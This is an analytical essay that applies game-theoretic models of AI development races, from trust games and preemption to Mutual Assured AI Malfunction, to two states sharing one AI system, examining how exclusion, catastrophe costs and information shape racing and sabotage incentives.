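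For two users of one AI, capability would mean skill and resources in using it for strategic ends. Safety would mean the testing and human review they do before acting on its plans or letting it act for them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, define enmity, e, as the opportunity cost of losing. It can be high because the states are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that lacking it is dangerous. Even bitter rivals wouldn't take great risks in a race for a slightly better fighter jet. The expectation that A will cut B off raises e, even if the two states have no old quarrel.

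Sharing also tends to make the lead, Δ, small, since both sides have the same system. If Δ were 0.05 and e were 1, the leader's safety would be 0.05. A race between users of one AI could therefore combine a narrow lead with a heavy penalty for losing, which is the worst combination in this model. The result is this extreme partly because, in the model, a team can trade safety for speed one for one and the higher score always wins. A real leader might win despite being a little slower, and would then have less reason to cut its precautions so far.

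### From a trust game to preemption

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies. A state can pause, which makes its eventual superintelligence completely safe, or race, which gives a safety level of 0.85. They base the remaining 15 per cent risk of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1.

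The definition of W includes hostility, how quickly a win becomes military power, and any benefits that spill over to the loser. Continued access to a shared AI would be one such benefit.

A contest function converts the capability gap into a chance of winning. If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect on a state's chances as adding 0.15 to its capability.

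The model has four possible outcomes, or worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states find it best to pause.
- **Trust:** each state prefers to pause if the other pauses, but races if the other races.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears being overtaken more than it fears a catastrophe.

Take two equally capable states and set σ at 0.2. Racing against a pausing rival then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, a state prefers to pause if C is above

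- 1.76W − 1 when its rival pauses
- 3.16W − 1 when its rival races.

If C is 0.5 and W is 0.7, the thresholds are 0.23 and 1.22. C lies between them, so the states are in a trust game. If W is 1 instead, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. C is then below both, so the result is preemption. The expected payoffs to state A show what has changed.

| Choices | A's payoff if W = 0.7 | A's payoff if W = 1 |
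|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.48 | 0.35 |

When W is 0.7, A does best by copying B, but when W is 1, A does better by racing regardless of what B does. The higher W lowers A's payoff in every row, but it lowers the payoff from pausing more than the payoff from racing, because a state that pauses is more likely to lose.

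One can read the rise in W as the winner denying the AI to the loser, though Roussel and colleagues don't apply the model this way. The loser keeps something worth 0.3 if the winner leaves the AI open, and nothing if the winner excludes the loser or removes the AI. On this reading, for two states that would have trusted each other to pause, expected payoffs fall from 0.65 to 0.35 before either has won. Half of the fall comes from the loser's worse treatment and half from the race that the prospect of this treatment provokes.

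The winner could avoid this without being very generous. With C at 0.5, a mutual pause is stable as long as W is below about 0.85, so the loser needs to keep only about 0.15. Filtered access to the AI for medicine and industry might be worth that much, if B believed A would grant it. When W is below about 0.47, each state would pause even if its rival raced.

The example fixes the winner's payoff at 1, which is unlikely to be right because removal harms the winner too. If that harm lowered the value of winning below about 0.66 while the loser still got nothing, preemption would turn back into a trust game, because winning would no longer be worth the risk. Exclusion lets the winner keep the AI, which may make winning more valuable. The prospect of exclusion could therefore make the race more intense than the prospect of removal would, even if B got nothing in either case.

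Leaving the AI open could also make winning less attractive, since the loser might use it to copy the winner's capability. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) finds a similar effect in commercial research, where the usual conclusions about research races may fail if the losing firm can benefit from the discovery afterwards. In the paper's model, industry leaders develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult. If that carried over to states, an AI that stayed open would weaken the motive to race by making defeat less damaging and victory less valuable.

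The outcome is also sensitive to the other numbers. If σ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, a mutual pause would be stable only with C above 2.59W − 1. At W = 0.7 that threshold is 0.81, so the states would race even if they expected the AI to stay open. Much of the uncertainty in σ is about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. Users of a shared AI already have a working system and may doubt only whether it can win a strategic contest for them. The lower σ may therefore describe them better, which would make a promise of continued access less effective.

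A higher C favors pausing instead. Above 0.76, a mutual pause is stable even if the loser gets nothing, and above 2.16, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would kill everybody would put C well above 2.16, although *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster suffered by both winner and loser cancels out of their calculations.

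### The side that is behind

Denying the AI to the loser matters most to the party that expects to lose. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, C is 1 and σ is again 0.2. The laggard has a 27 per cent chance of winning if both states pause and a 44 per cent chance if only it races. When W is 0.7, the laggard gets 0.49 by pausing and 0.48 by racing, so it pauses. When W is 1, it gets 0.27 by pausing and 0.31 by racing, so it races. The frontrunner pauses in both cases, so the expected loss of the AI changes only the laggard's behaviour and produces the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

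Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study laggards in more detail. Two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, each state can wait or deploy a more or less capable version. The most capable version a state knows how to build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest chance of causing a disaster, because the state has had the least time to understand it. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

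In the safest equilibrium of this model, raising enmity, e, never makes a disaster less likely. The laggard gambles if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. Otherwise, it waits until it has caught up. If the laggard gambles, the leader may also take more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

B is likely to be a capable laggard, since it has the same AI as A. If B also expects defeat to be permanent, it meets both conditions for gambling. Helping B catch up could then make the race safer, because a state that knows more can get the same performance at less risk.

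This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom a narrow gap is the most dangerous kind. In their older model, each team chooses once between speed and safety, so a close rival forces the leader to give up safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait and learn, so a state that has drawn level has less need to take a desperate chance. Which model fits A and B better depends on whether they have time to learn. If the AI could give one of them a decisive advantage within days of a serious attempt, the older model probably fits better.

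Stafford and colleagues also find that a safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, where e is 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore tempt both states to deploy. At a higher e, states tolerate more risk. A modest improvement in the safety of the shared AI might thus encourage B to use it for a bid it would otherwise think too dangerous.

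There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants played a game in which unsafe development was faster and paid better. They often chose it in every version of the game, even at the highest level of private risk, 0.9. The main result was that falling behind drove participants toward unsafe development. This fits the idea of a frustrated laggard, but the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also hit the other side. Volunteers playing for small stakes are also a weak guide to governments, which have advisers and more time to think.

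### More racers

A widely shared AI may have many users who could try to win the race with it. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races with two and five teams. Each percentage is the chance of a disaster, averaged over the capabilities the teams might have.

| μ | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
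|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all these cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, so that skill counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the three extra teams lower the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

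Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result for companies. Gan asks how large a cut in accumulated catastrophe risk a racing laboratory would demand before accepting one more month of delay. The answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the required cut is 0.050 with two laboratories, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

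In that calibration, a losing laboratory gets a quarter of what the winner gets. If the losers got nothing and the prize stayed the same, π would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the figure for three laboratories would nearly double, to 0.158. In this example, the loser's prospects matter more than adding a fourth competitor.

Gan also considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately and so work from one shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears and the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have agreed on. A and B share less, because they have the same AI but each keeps what it learns from using it to itself. A private discovery about how to win with the AI is enough to restart the contest.

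### What the racers know about each other

In the table, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information usually increases the danger. The last row shows an exception. With low enmity and a low μ, the race is safer when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

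Emery-Xu and colleagues explain when each pattern holds by adding a measure of decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead in performance settles the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, so public knowledge is more dangerous there than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer.

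The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. Information had the opposite effect when the public launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, revealed a close contest and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence for it, because they were chosen as illustrations and many other things influenced both programmes.

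Two users of one AI probably know more about each other's capability than states with separate secret projects do. If the AI is also powerful enough to make small leads decisive, they are in the situation where Emery-Xu and colleagues expect knowledge to do harm. In their model, there is a further danger when the eventual loser can also cause a disaster. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, if the two sides' precautions count equally, safety falls by half at an enmity of 1 but by only a fifth at 0.4. It falls because each side neglects precautions that would mainly benefit a rival it would hate to see win.

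More recent work suggests that information about a rival can help sustain a mutual slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If a firm can hide a new system before deploying it, it can break a mutual slowdown and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown lasts only if the period in which a firm can hide a system is short enough. The operator of a hosted AI could shorten this period by telling each party how the other was using the AI, which is harder to arrange when each has its own copy.

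Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection restores that equilibrium.

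*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also gives a reason to doubt that worse prospects for the loser always intensify a race. In its model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, making a rival's progress more harmful widens the range of risks at which a mutual slowdown can last, because two firms racing side by side then gain less from racing. But no lead in the model is final, so a firm can always respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too. B would lose that option if A won a decisive advantage and then took away the AI.

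## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains the race

Formal models differ on whether two sides race less as the possible disaster gets worse, if losing control of an AI would ruin the winner as well as the loser. In several models, including the one by Roussel and colleagues, a bad enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan finds that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy their AI.

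### A cost high enough to hold both sides back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. Being first is worth more than being second by g (A − B in the report's notation). If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

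Suppose a country's rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, the country raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)g on average, but it also brings the cost c on both of them. It does better to hold back if

(0.5 − x)g < c.

If this condition holds, the game is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game; otherwise it is a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and x is 0.25, so the left side of the condition is 2.

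| Choices | State A's payoff if c = 1 | State A's payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Only A accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only B accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, A does better by accelerating, whether or not B does. When c is 3, A does best by copying B. In the bottom two rows, where B accelerates, A gains 2 by accelerating too. The gain is the same for both values of c because A loses c whether or not it accelerates.

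The report doesn't consider a shared AI, but a winner's decision about one could affect g, the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs. If the winner excluded the loser from the AI and cut the loser's payoff from 2 to 0, g would rise from 8 to 10. The cost of a catastrophe, c, would then have to exceed 2.5 instead of 2 to restrain the race, so a catastrophe costing 2.25 would no longer be enough. Removing the AI might not widen the gap, because it harms the winner too. If removal cut the loser's payoff to 0 but also lowered the winner's from 10 to 8, g would still be 8.

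Even when the condition holds, each state will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Accelerating gains A (0.5 − x)g whatever B does, but it adds the loss c only if B holds back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability y, A should hold back when yc is greater than (0.5 − x)g. In the example, this means y must be above two-thirds when c is 3, but only above 10 per cent when c is 20.

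Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think racing is very dangerous for the states involved. They start from the assumptions that motivate a race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. An AI that could overwhelm any army would be disastrous if its owner lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would make losing control more likely. The few people in charge of the AI could also seize power at home. Each state should therefore prefer to show restraint if the other does too.

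Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 2 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They therefore argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

They also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. A state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to less than 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even though superintelligence would be no more dangerous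 than before.

Inspecting how states use a shared AI would be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect inspecting a superintelligence project to be. They cite research suggesting that arms control works best when a technology's military use is easy to tell from its civilian use and the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. They think a superintelligence project meets both conditions until someone finishes one, while AI in general meets neither. A shared AI that both states already use for ordinary work looks much more like AI in general. B's inspectors might have to read A's requests to tell medical research from weapons research, and they could learn many unrelated secrets by doing so.

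### How the cost cancels

Tan considers the last stage of a race, when each player can deploy an AI before the other does. The leader pays I to deploy it. With probability p the AI is aligned with its operators' aims and produces a value V. The follower receives a share S of that value and the leader keeps the rest. If the AI is misaligned, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

- **Leader:** (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
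- **Follower:** SpV − (1 − p)D

A player would rather lead than follow when the leader's payoff is higher. To find the value of V at which a player is indifferent, set the two payoffs equal. The term (1 − p)D appears in both, so it cancels, leaving

(1 − S)pV − I = SpV,

and therefore

V = I / (p(1 − 2S)).

If I = 10, p = 0.5 and the follower gets nothing, the players start deploying when V reaches 20. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, they wait until V reaches 40. D does not affect either threshold.

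A player may prefer leading to following even when leading has a negative expected payoff. Suppose V is 60, D is 100 and S is 0. The leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50, so each player hurries to lead, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 20 to 120, where the leader would break even. Doubling D raises the upper end to 220 but leaves the lower end at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race at an expected loss, without discouraging them from racing.

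The follower's payoff may give too little weight to the fear of defeat. Tan describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, but in the formula, a follower with no share neither gains nor loses from an aligned AI. If the leader's aligned AI also took away 10 of what the follower has now, the players would start deploying when V reached 10 instead of 20.

With a shared AI, S would depend on what the players expect the winner to do. If B expects to keep access worth a quarter of the total, the players deploy at twice the value they would if B expected exclusion or removal to leave it with nothing. This is one reason Tan proposes sharing the prize, along with making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for it. But if the winner also lost half of V by removing the AI, the players would again wait until V reached 40, even if the loser got nothing.

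A shared AI may also make the investment I small, because neither side has to build the system and each invests only in its own strategic bid. Halving I would halve the value at which the players deploy.

### Is restraint still a joint choice?

Tan attributes the conflict with the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start racing, while his players assume the rival is already racing. The arithmetic supports this explanation. In the RAND model, the catastrophe affects a state's decision through yc, the harm it would cause multiplied by the chance that the rival would have held back. If that chance is zero, the catastrophe cannot deter a state, however great the harm. The two models therefore give the same result when the rival is certain to race, and the remaining dispute is over how likely the rival is to race.

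In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its opponent is certain to race regardless. They consider this scenario unrealistic, because no state is guaranteed to race and one that refrains makes its rivals less likely to start. On this view, a state that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one. Writing in 2025, they saw few signs of a race between governments. States were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers released many leading models openly.

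Rendall and colleagues were still doubtful in October 2026. China did not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and the United States had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They acknowledge that President Trump talks about AI as a contest with one winner, but cite research tracing the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States.

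This is fairly good evidence about a race to build AI, which needs a lot of money, chips and skilled people, but much weaker evidence about a race to exploit a shared AI. If A and B already have the system, either could begin a strategic bid with a small staff and ordinary access. B could therefore be almost sure that A was racing, or be badly wrong about it, without seeing any unusual spending.

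The same three authors describe a "triple risk" for a state that joins an AI race: its rival may overtake it anyway, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Only the loss of control fits Tan's cancellation well. Being overtaken hurts only the loser, and avoiding that is the reason to race. A war would hurt both sides, but a state may make one less likely by not racing, so the harm from war still counts against racing.

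The RAND model also assumes that both countries agree on the cost, c. Suppose that in the earlier example A puts c at 3 and B puts it at 1. B then accelerates whatever A does, and A's best reply is to accelerate too, so the less worried state determines what both do. Rendall and colleagues think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also quote a warning that other officials may knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Better evidence of danger would not change the minds of officials who would rather risk disaster than lose, though it would persuade those who doubt the danger.

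*Against racing to AGI* argues for restraint by disputing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The paper lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because racing is dangerous, lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is hard to gain, and raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. Together, these changes turn the dilemma into a trust game.

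Only the order of these numbers matters, and the danger of racing does not change the game by itself. Racing is still dominant with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, partly because the paper applies the danger only to mutual racing. In the RAND model, a single accelerating country is enough to cause the catastrophe. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also reduced the payoff for racing alone to reflect the danger, their argument would have depended less on doubts about a decisive advantage. They have another reason to think the danger is large, because even an AI that obeys its operators could lead to misuse, a preventive war or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems.

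States might also be able to react to each other before the race ends. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Both countries promise to keep to the baseline, and after any breach both accelerate permanently. With the earlier payoffs and c at 1, racing is dominant in a single round. Suppose a country that accelerates alone also earns 0.5 in any round that ends without AGI, and that there are no other earnings before AGI arrives. If AGI has a chance r of arriving in each round, keeping the promise is worth 6 and breaking it is worth 5.5 + 1.5r, so the promise holds if r is below one in three.

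Here even a modest catastrophe restrains the race, because a country that breaks the promise will probably face the dangerous pace that follows. If c were zero, a country would always gain by breaking the promise. For a shared AI, r is the chance that one round of effort turns the AI into a decisive advantage. This chance may be high when both sides already have a working system, in which case neither could count on having time to punish a breach.

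In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. The paper models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike increases competition and instability. Root finds that cooperation against the spread of AGI may become possible when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. This is compatible with the other RAND model if each state's restraint slows the build-up, because a state then has some influence over the danger even when its rival continues.

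### When waiting makes the leader more careful

The cancellation also requires that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival fears retaliation. The harm from a failed strike then lowers only the payoff from striking. If p is the chance of disarming the enemy, a first strike becomes attractive when V reaches (I + (1 − p)D)/p. This threshold is 120 with the earlier numbers, and it rises as war becomes more destructive.

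An AI race could fall between these two cases. Suppose A rushes because B is close behind. If A can see that B is waiting, A spends longer on safety, and the chance that A's use of the AI goes as intended rises from p to q. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment after t months of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. At λ = 0.1, this chance reaches 0.5 after about seven months and 0.7 after about twelve, so B's waiting would need to lead A to spend about five more months on safety research to raise it from 0.5 to 0.7.

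B now compares deploying first, at p, with waiting for a more careful A, at q. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

V = (I + (q − p)D) / ((1 − S)p − Sq).

If q equals p, this is Tan's original formula. Otherwise D no longer cancels. The table shows the value at which B deploys when I is 10 and p is 0.5.

| Chance that A's AI is aligned if B waits (q) | S = 0, D = 100 | S = 0, D = 200 | S = 0.25, D = 100 | S = 0.25, D = 200 |
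|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as safe as B's | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.7, because A slows down | 60 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 0.45, because A is less careful than B | 10 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

If B's waiting makes A more careful, a worse catastrophe gives B more reason to wait. The cancellation therefore applies to a leader who will deploy at the same time and with the same care whatever the follower does, and has little bearing on a leader who is hurrying mainly because of the follower.

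The bottom row corresponds to an extension that Tan works out himself. A player who thinks its rival is careless has another reason to deploy first, and that reason gets stronger as D increases. Both players can believe this of each other. Tan finds the belief in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified moving fast partly by their own concern for safety.

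Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race, even if it convinced everyone that a real catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. In the table, the effect seems to depend on what the players believe about each other. With no share for the loser, doubling D raises the value at which B deploys from 60 to 100 if B expects its patience to make A more careful. If B thinks A is reckless, doubling D lowers that value from 10 to 0, and B deploys at once.

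Two users of one AI have less reason for such distrust. Neither can claim to have built the safer system, although each may think it handles the system better. If the main danger is a flaw in the AI that more time for safety work would reveal, both benefit from waiting. If nobody can find the flaw in a few extra months, q stays close to p and the prospect of catastrophe has almost no influence on the race.

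A also has to notice that B is waiting. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can ignore the rival and wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. When the rival gets close, the same monitoring can set off a sprint, because a player that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe AI in self-defence. Users of a shared AI start out close, so they may never have the calm period. Even if B's patience makes A more careful, the AI's expected fate still affects how long B waits. At D = 100, B would wait until V reached 150 if it expected to keep a quarter of the value, but only until V reached 60 if it expected to keep nothing.

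## Why a losing rival may strike the AI first

A state that expects to lose the race can hurry, wait, or attack the AI. If B, the losing state, destroys the shared system before A uses it to win, B gives up everything it could have done with the AI but deprives A of the means to dominate it.

Such an attack is preventive if B wants to stop A from growing stronger, and preemptive if B thinks A is about to attack. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the Perry World House collection, considers preventive attack the most important path from an AI race to war. He thinks it might be especially likely if a competitor seemed about to win and monopolise the technology. In his view, leaders' beliefs about the AI matter more than its actual capabilities, so a mistaken fear could be enough to start a war.

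### When B should strike

B should strike when its expected loss from A's victory exceeds the cost of the strike plus the value of continued access to the AI. In symbols,

wH > K + U.

Here w is the chance that A wins if B does nothing, H is the harm A's victory would do to B, K is B's loss from carrying out the strike and from any retaliation, and U is the value to B of using the AI. Suppose w is 0.4, H is 10, K is 1.5 and U is 4. B's expected loss is 4 if it does nothing (wH) and 5.5 if it strikes (K + U), so it holds back. If each state had its own AI, B could destroy A's and keep using its own. U would then drop out of the condition, and B would strike because 4 is more than 1.5.

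Sharing can therefore protect an AI from attack, but only while B expects to keep its access. Let x be the chance that A excludes B, and s the chance that a strike works. If B loses its access after striking, whether or not the strike works, the condition becomes

swH > K + (1 − x)U.

The table shows how likely exclusion must be before B strikes. The top row uses the values above and assumes the strike is certain to work. Each other row changes one assumption.

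| Situation | B strikes if the chance of exclusion is above |
|---|---|
| Original values | 37.5% |
| A's chance of winning rises to 0.5 | 12.5% |
| A strike works only half the time | 87.5% |
| The AI is worth only 2 to B | B strikes even if exclusion is impossible |
| B has its own copy of the AI | B strikes even if exclusion is impossible |

A user that gains little from the AI has little reason not to attack it. IAPS similarly argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't compete in any other way. Mueller describes the opposite case, in which China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology afterwards. An attack would then be counterproductive. In his example, China would have to rely on espionage to follow close behind, but a state with access to a shared AI could do so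 without stealing anything.

The bottom row shows a drawback of copied weights. They protect B from exclusion, but they also let B attack A's system without losing its own. However, B can also use its copy to defend itself, which makes A less likely to win. With these numbers, B would hold back if its copy cut A's chance of winning below 0.15.

Under joint control with two keys, B can remove the AI by destroying its own key. If A didn't retaliate, B would lose only its access, worth 4, which equals its expected loss from A's victory. Any rise in A's chance of winning would then lead B to destroy its key.

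Excluding B from the AI increases what B would gain from a strike and reduces what it would lose. Suppose B puts A's chance of winning at 0.3 and is confident of keeping its access. A successful strike would prevent an expected loss of 3 but cause a loss of 5.5. B then learns that A will cut it off in a month, which makes its remaining access almost worthless and raises A's chance of winning to 0.6. A strike would now prevent an expected loss of 6 and cause a loss of only 1.5. B would also want to act within the month, while it can still use the AI to prepare.

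A would do better to cut B off without notice, as the US government did to foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But if B knows that no warning will come, it has to consider striking even when relations are calm. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, describe a similar case from Thomas Schelling. A homeowner and a burglar, both armed, meet in the house, and each is tempted to shoot for fear that the other will shoot first.

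Better protection for the AI lowers s, but Mueller warns that protection deters attackers only if attacking has some downside for them. If B is certain to lose its access and a strike has no downside for B, the condition holds for any s above zero. Some forms of sabotage need very little money, and B risks less retaliation if A can't tell who was responsible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduces Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence built on the losing rival's motive to strike first. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. If states expect such an attempt to fail, they should not make one.

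*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They therefore have a motive to intervene whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

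Losing rivals also have the means to strike, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Advanced AI projects depend on fragile chip supply chains and on data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Security at most laboratories was remarkably lax when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote, and improving it would take time and effort away from the race.

MAIM's name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, rivals instead act preemptively, disrupting a project they see as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't need guaranteed retaliation, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could identify the saboteur. They aim for less than permanent peace, hoping to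 delay destabilising projects for some years until states can move to a system of deterrence with better verification.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. This difference is serious because a state whose weapons can survive an attack can safely wait in a crisis, but a state that relies on sabotage may lose its chance to act by waiting.

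Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS paper, breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as challenger:

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a probability of about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

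Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still think the whole prediction is unlikely.

If the two countries shared one AI, the top probability would probably be lower. Delaney argues that the gap in capability is what matters, so China would be unlikely to expect disempowerment while its AI was nearly as good. Excluding China from the shared AI would open that gap.

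### Can rivals see the danger and stop it?

David Abecassis of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this kind of deterrence requires rivals to be able to monitor for some level of AI progress and halt it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on earlier red lines if necessary.

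Others doubt that a state could tell when a rival's progress warranted an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Delaney adds that a leader could expand its computing power in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so there may be no decisive moment to detect.

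Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the limit. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. These examples show that a vague threat can deter an obvious act, but they are less helpful if B can't tell whether A has acted at all, because B may then strike too early or too late.

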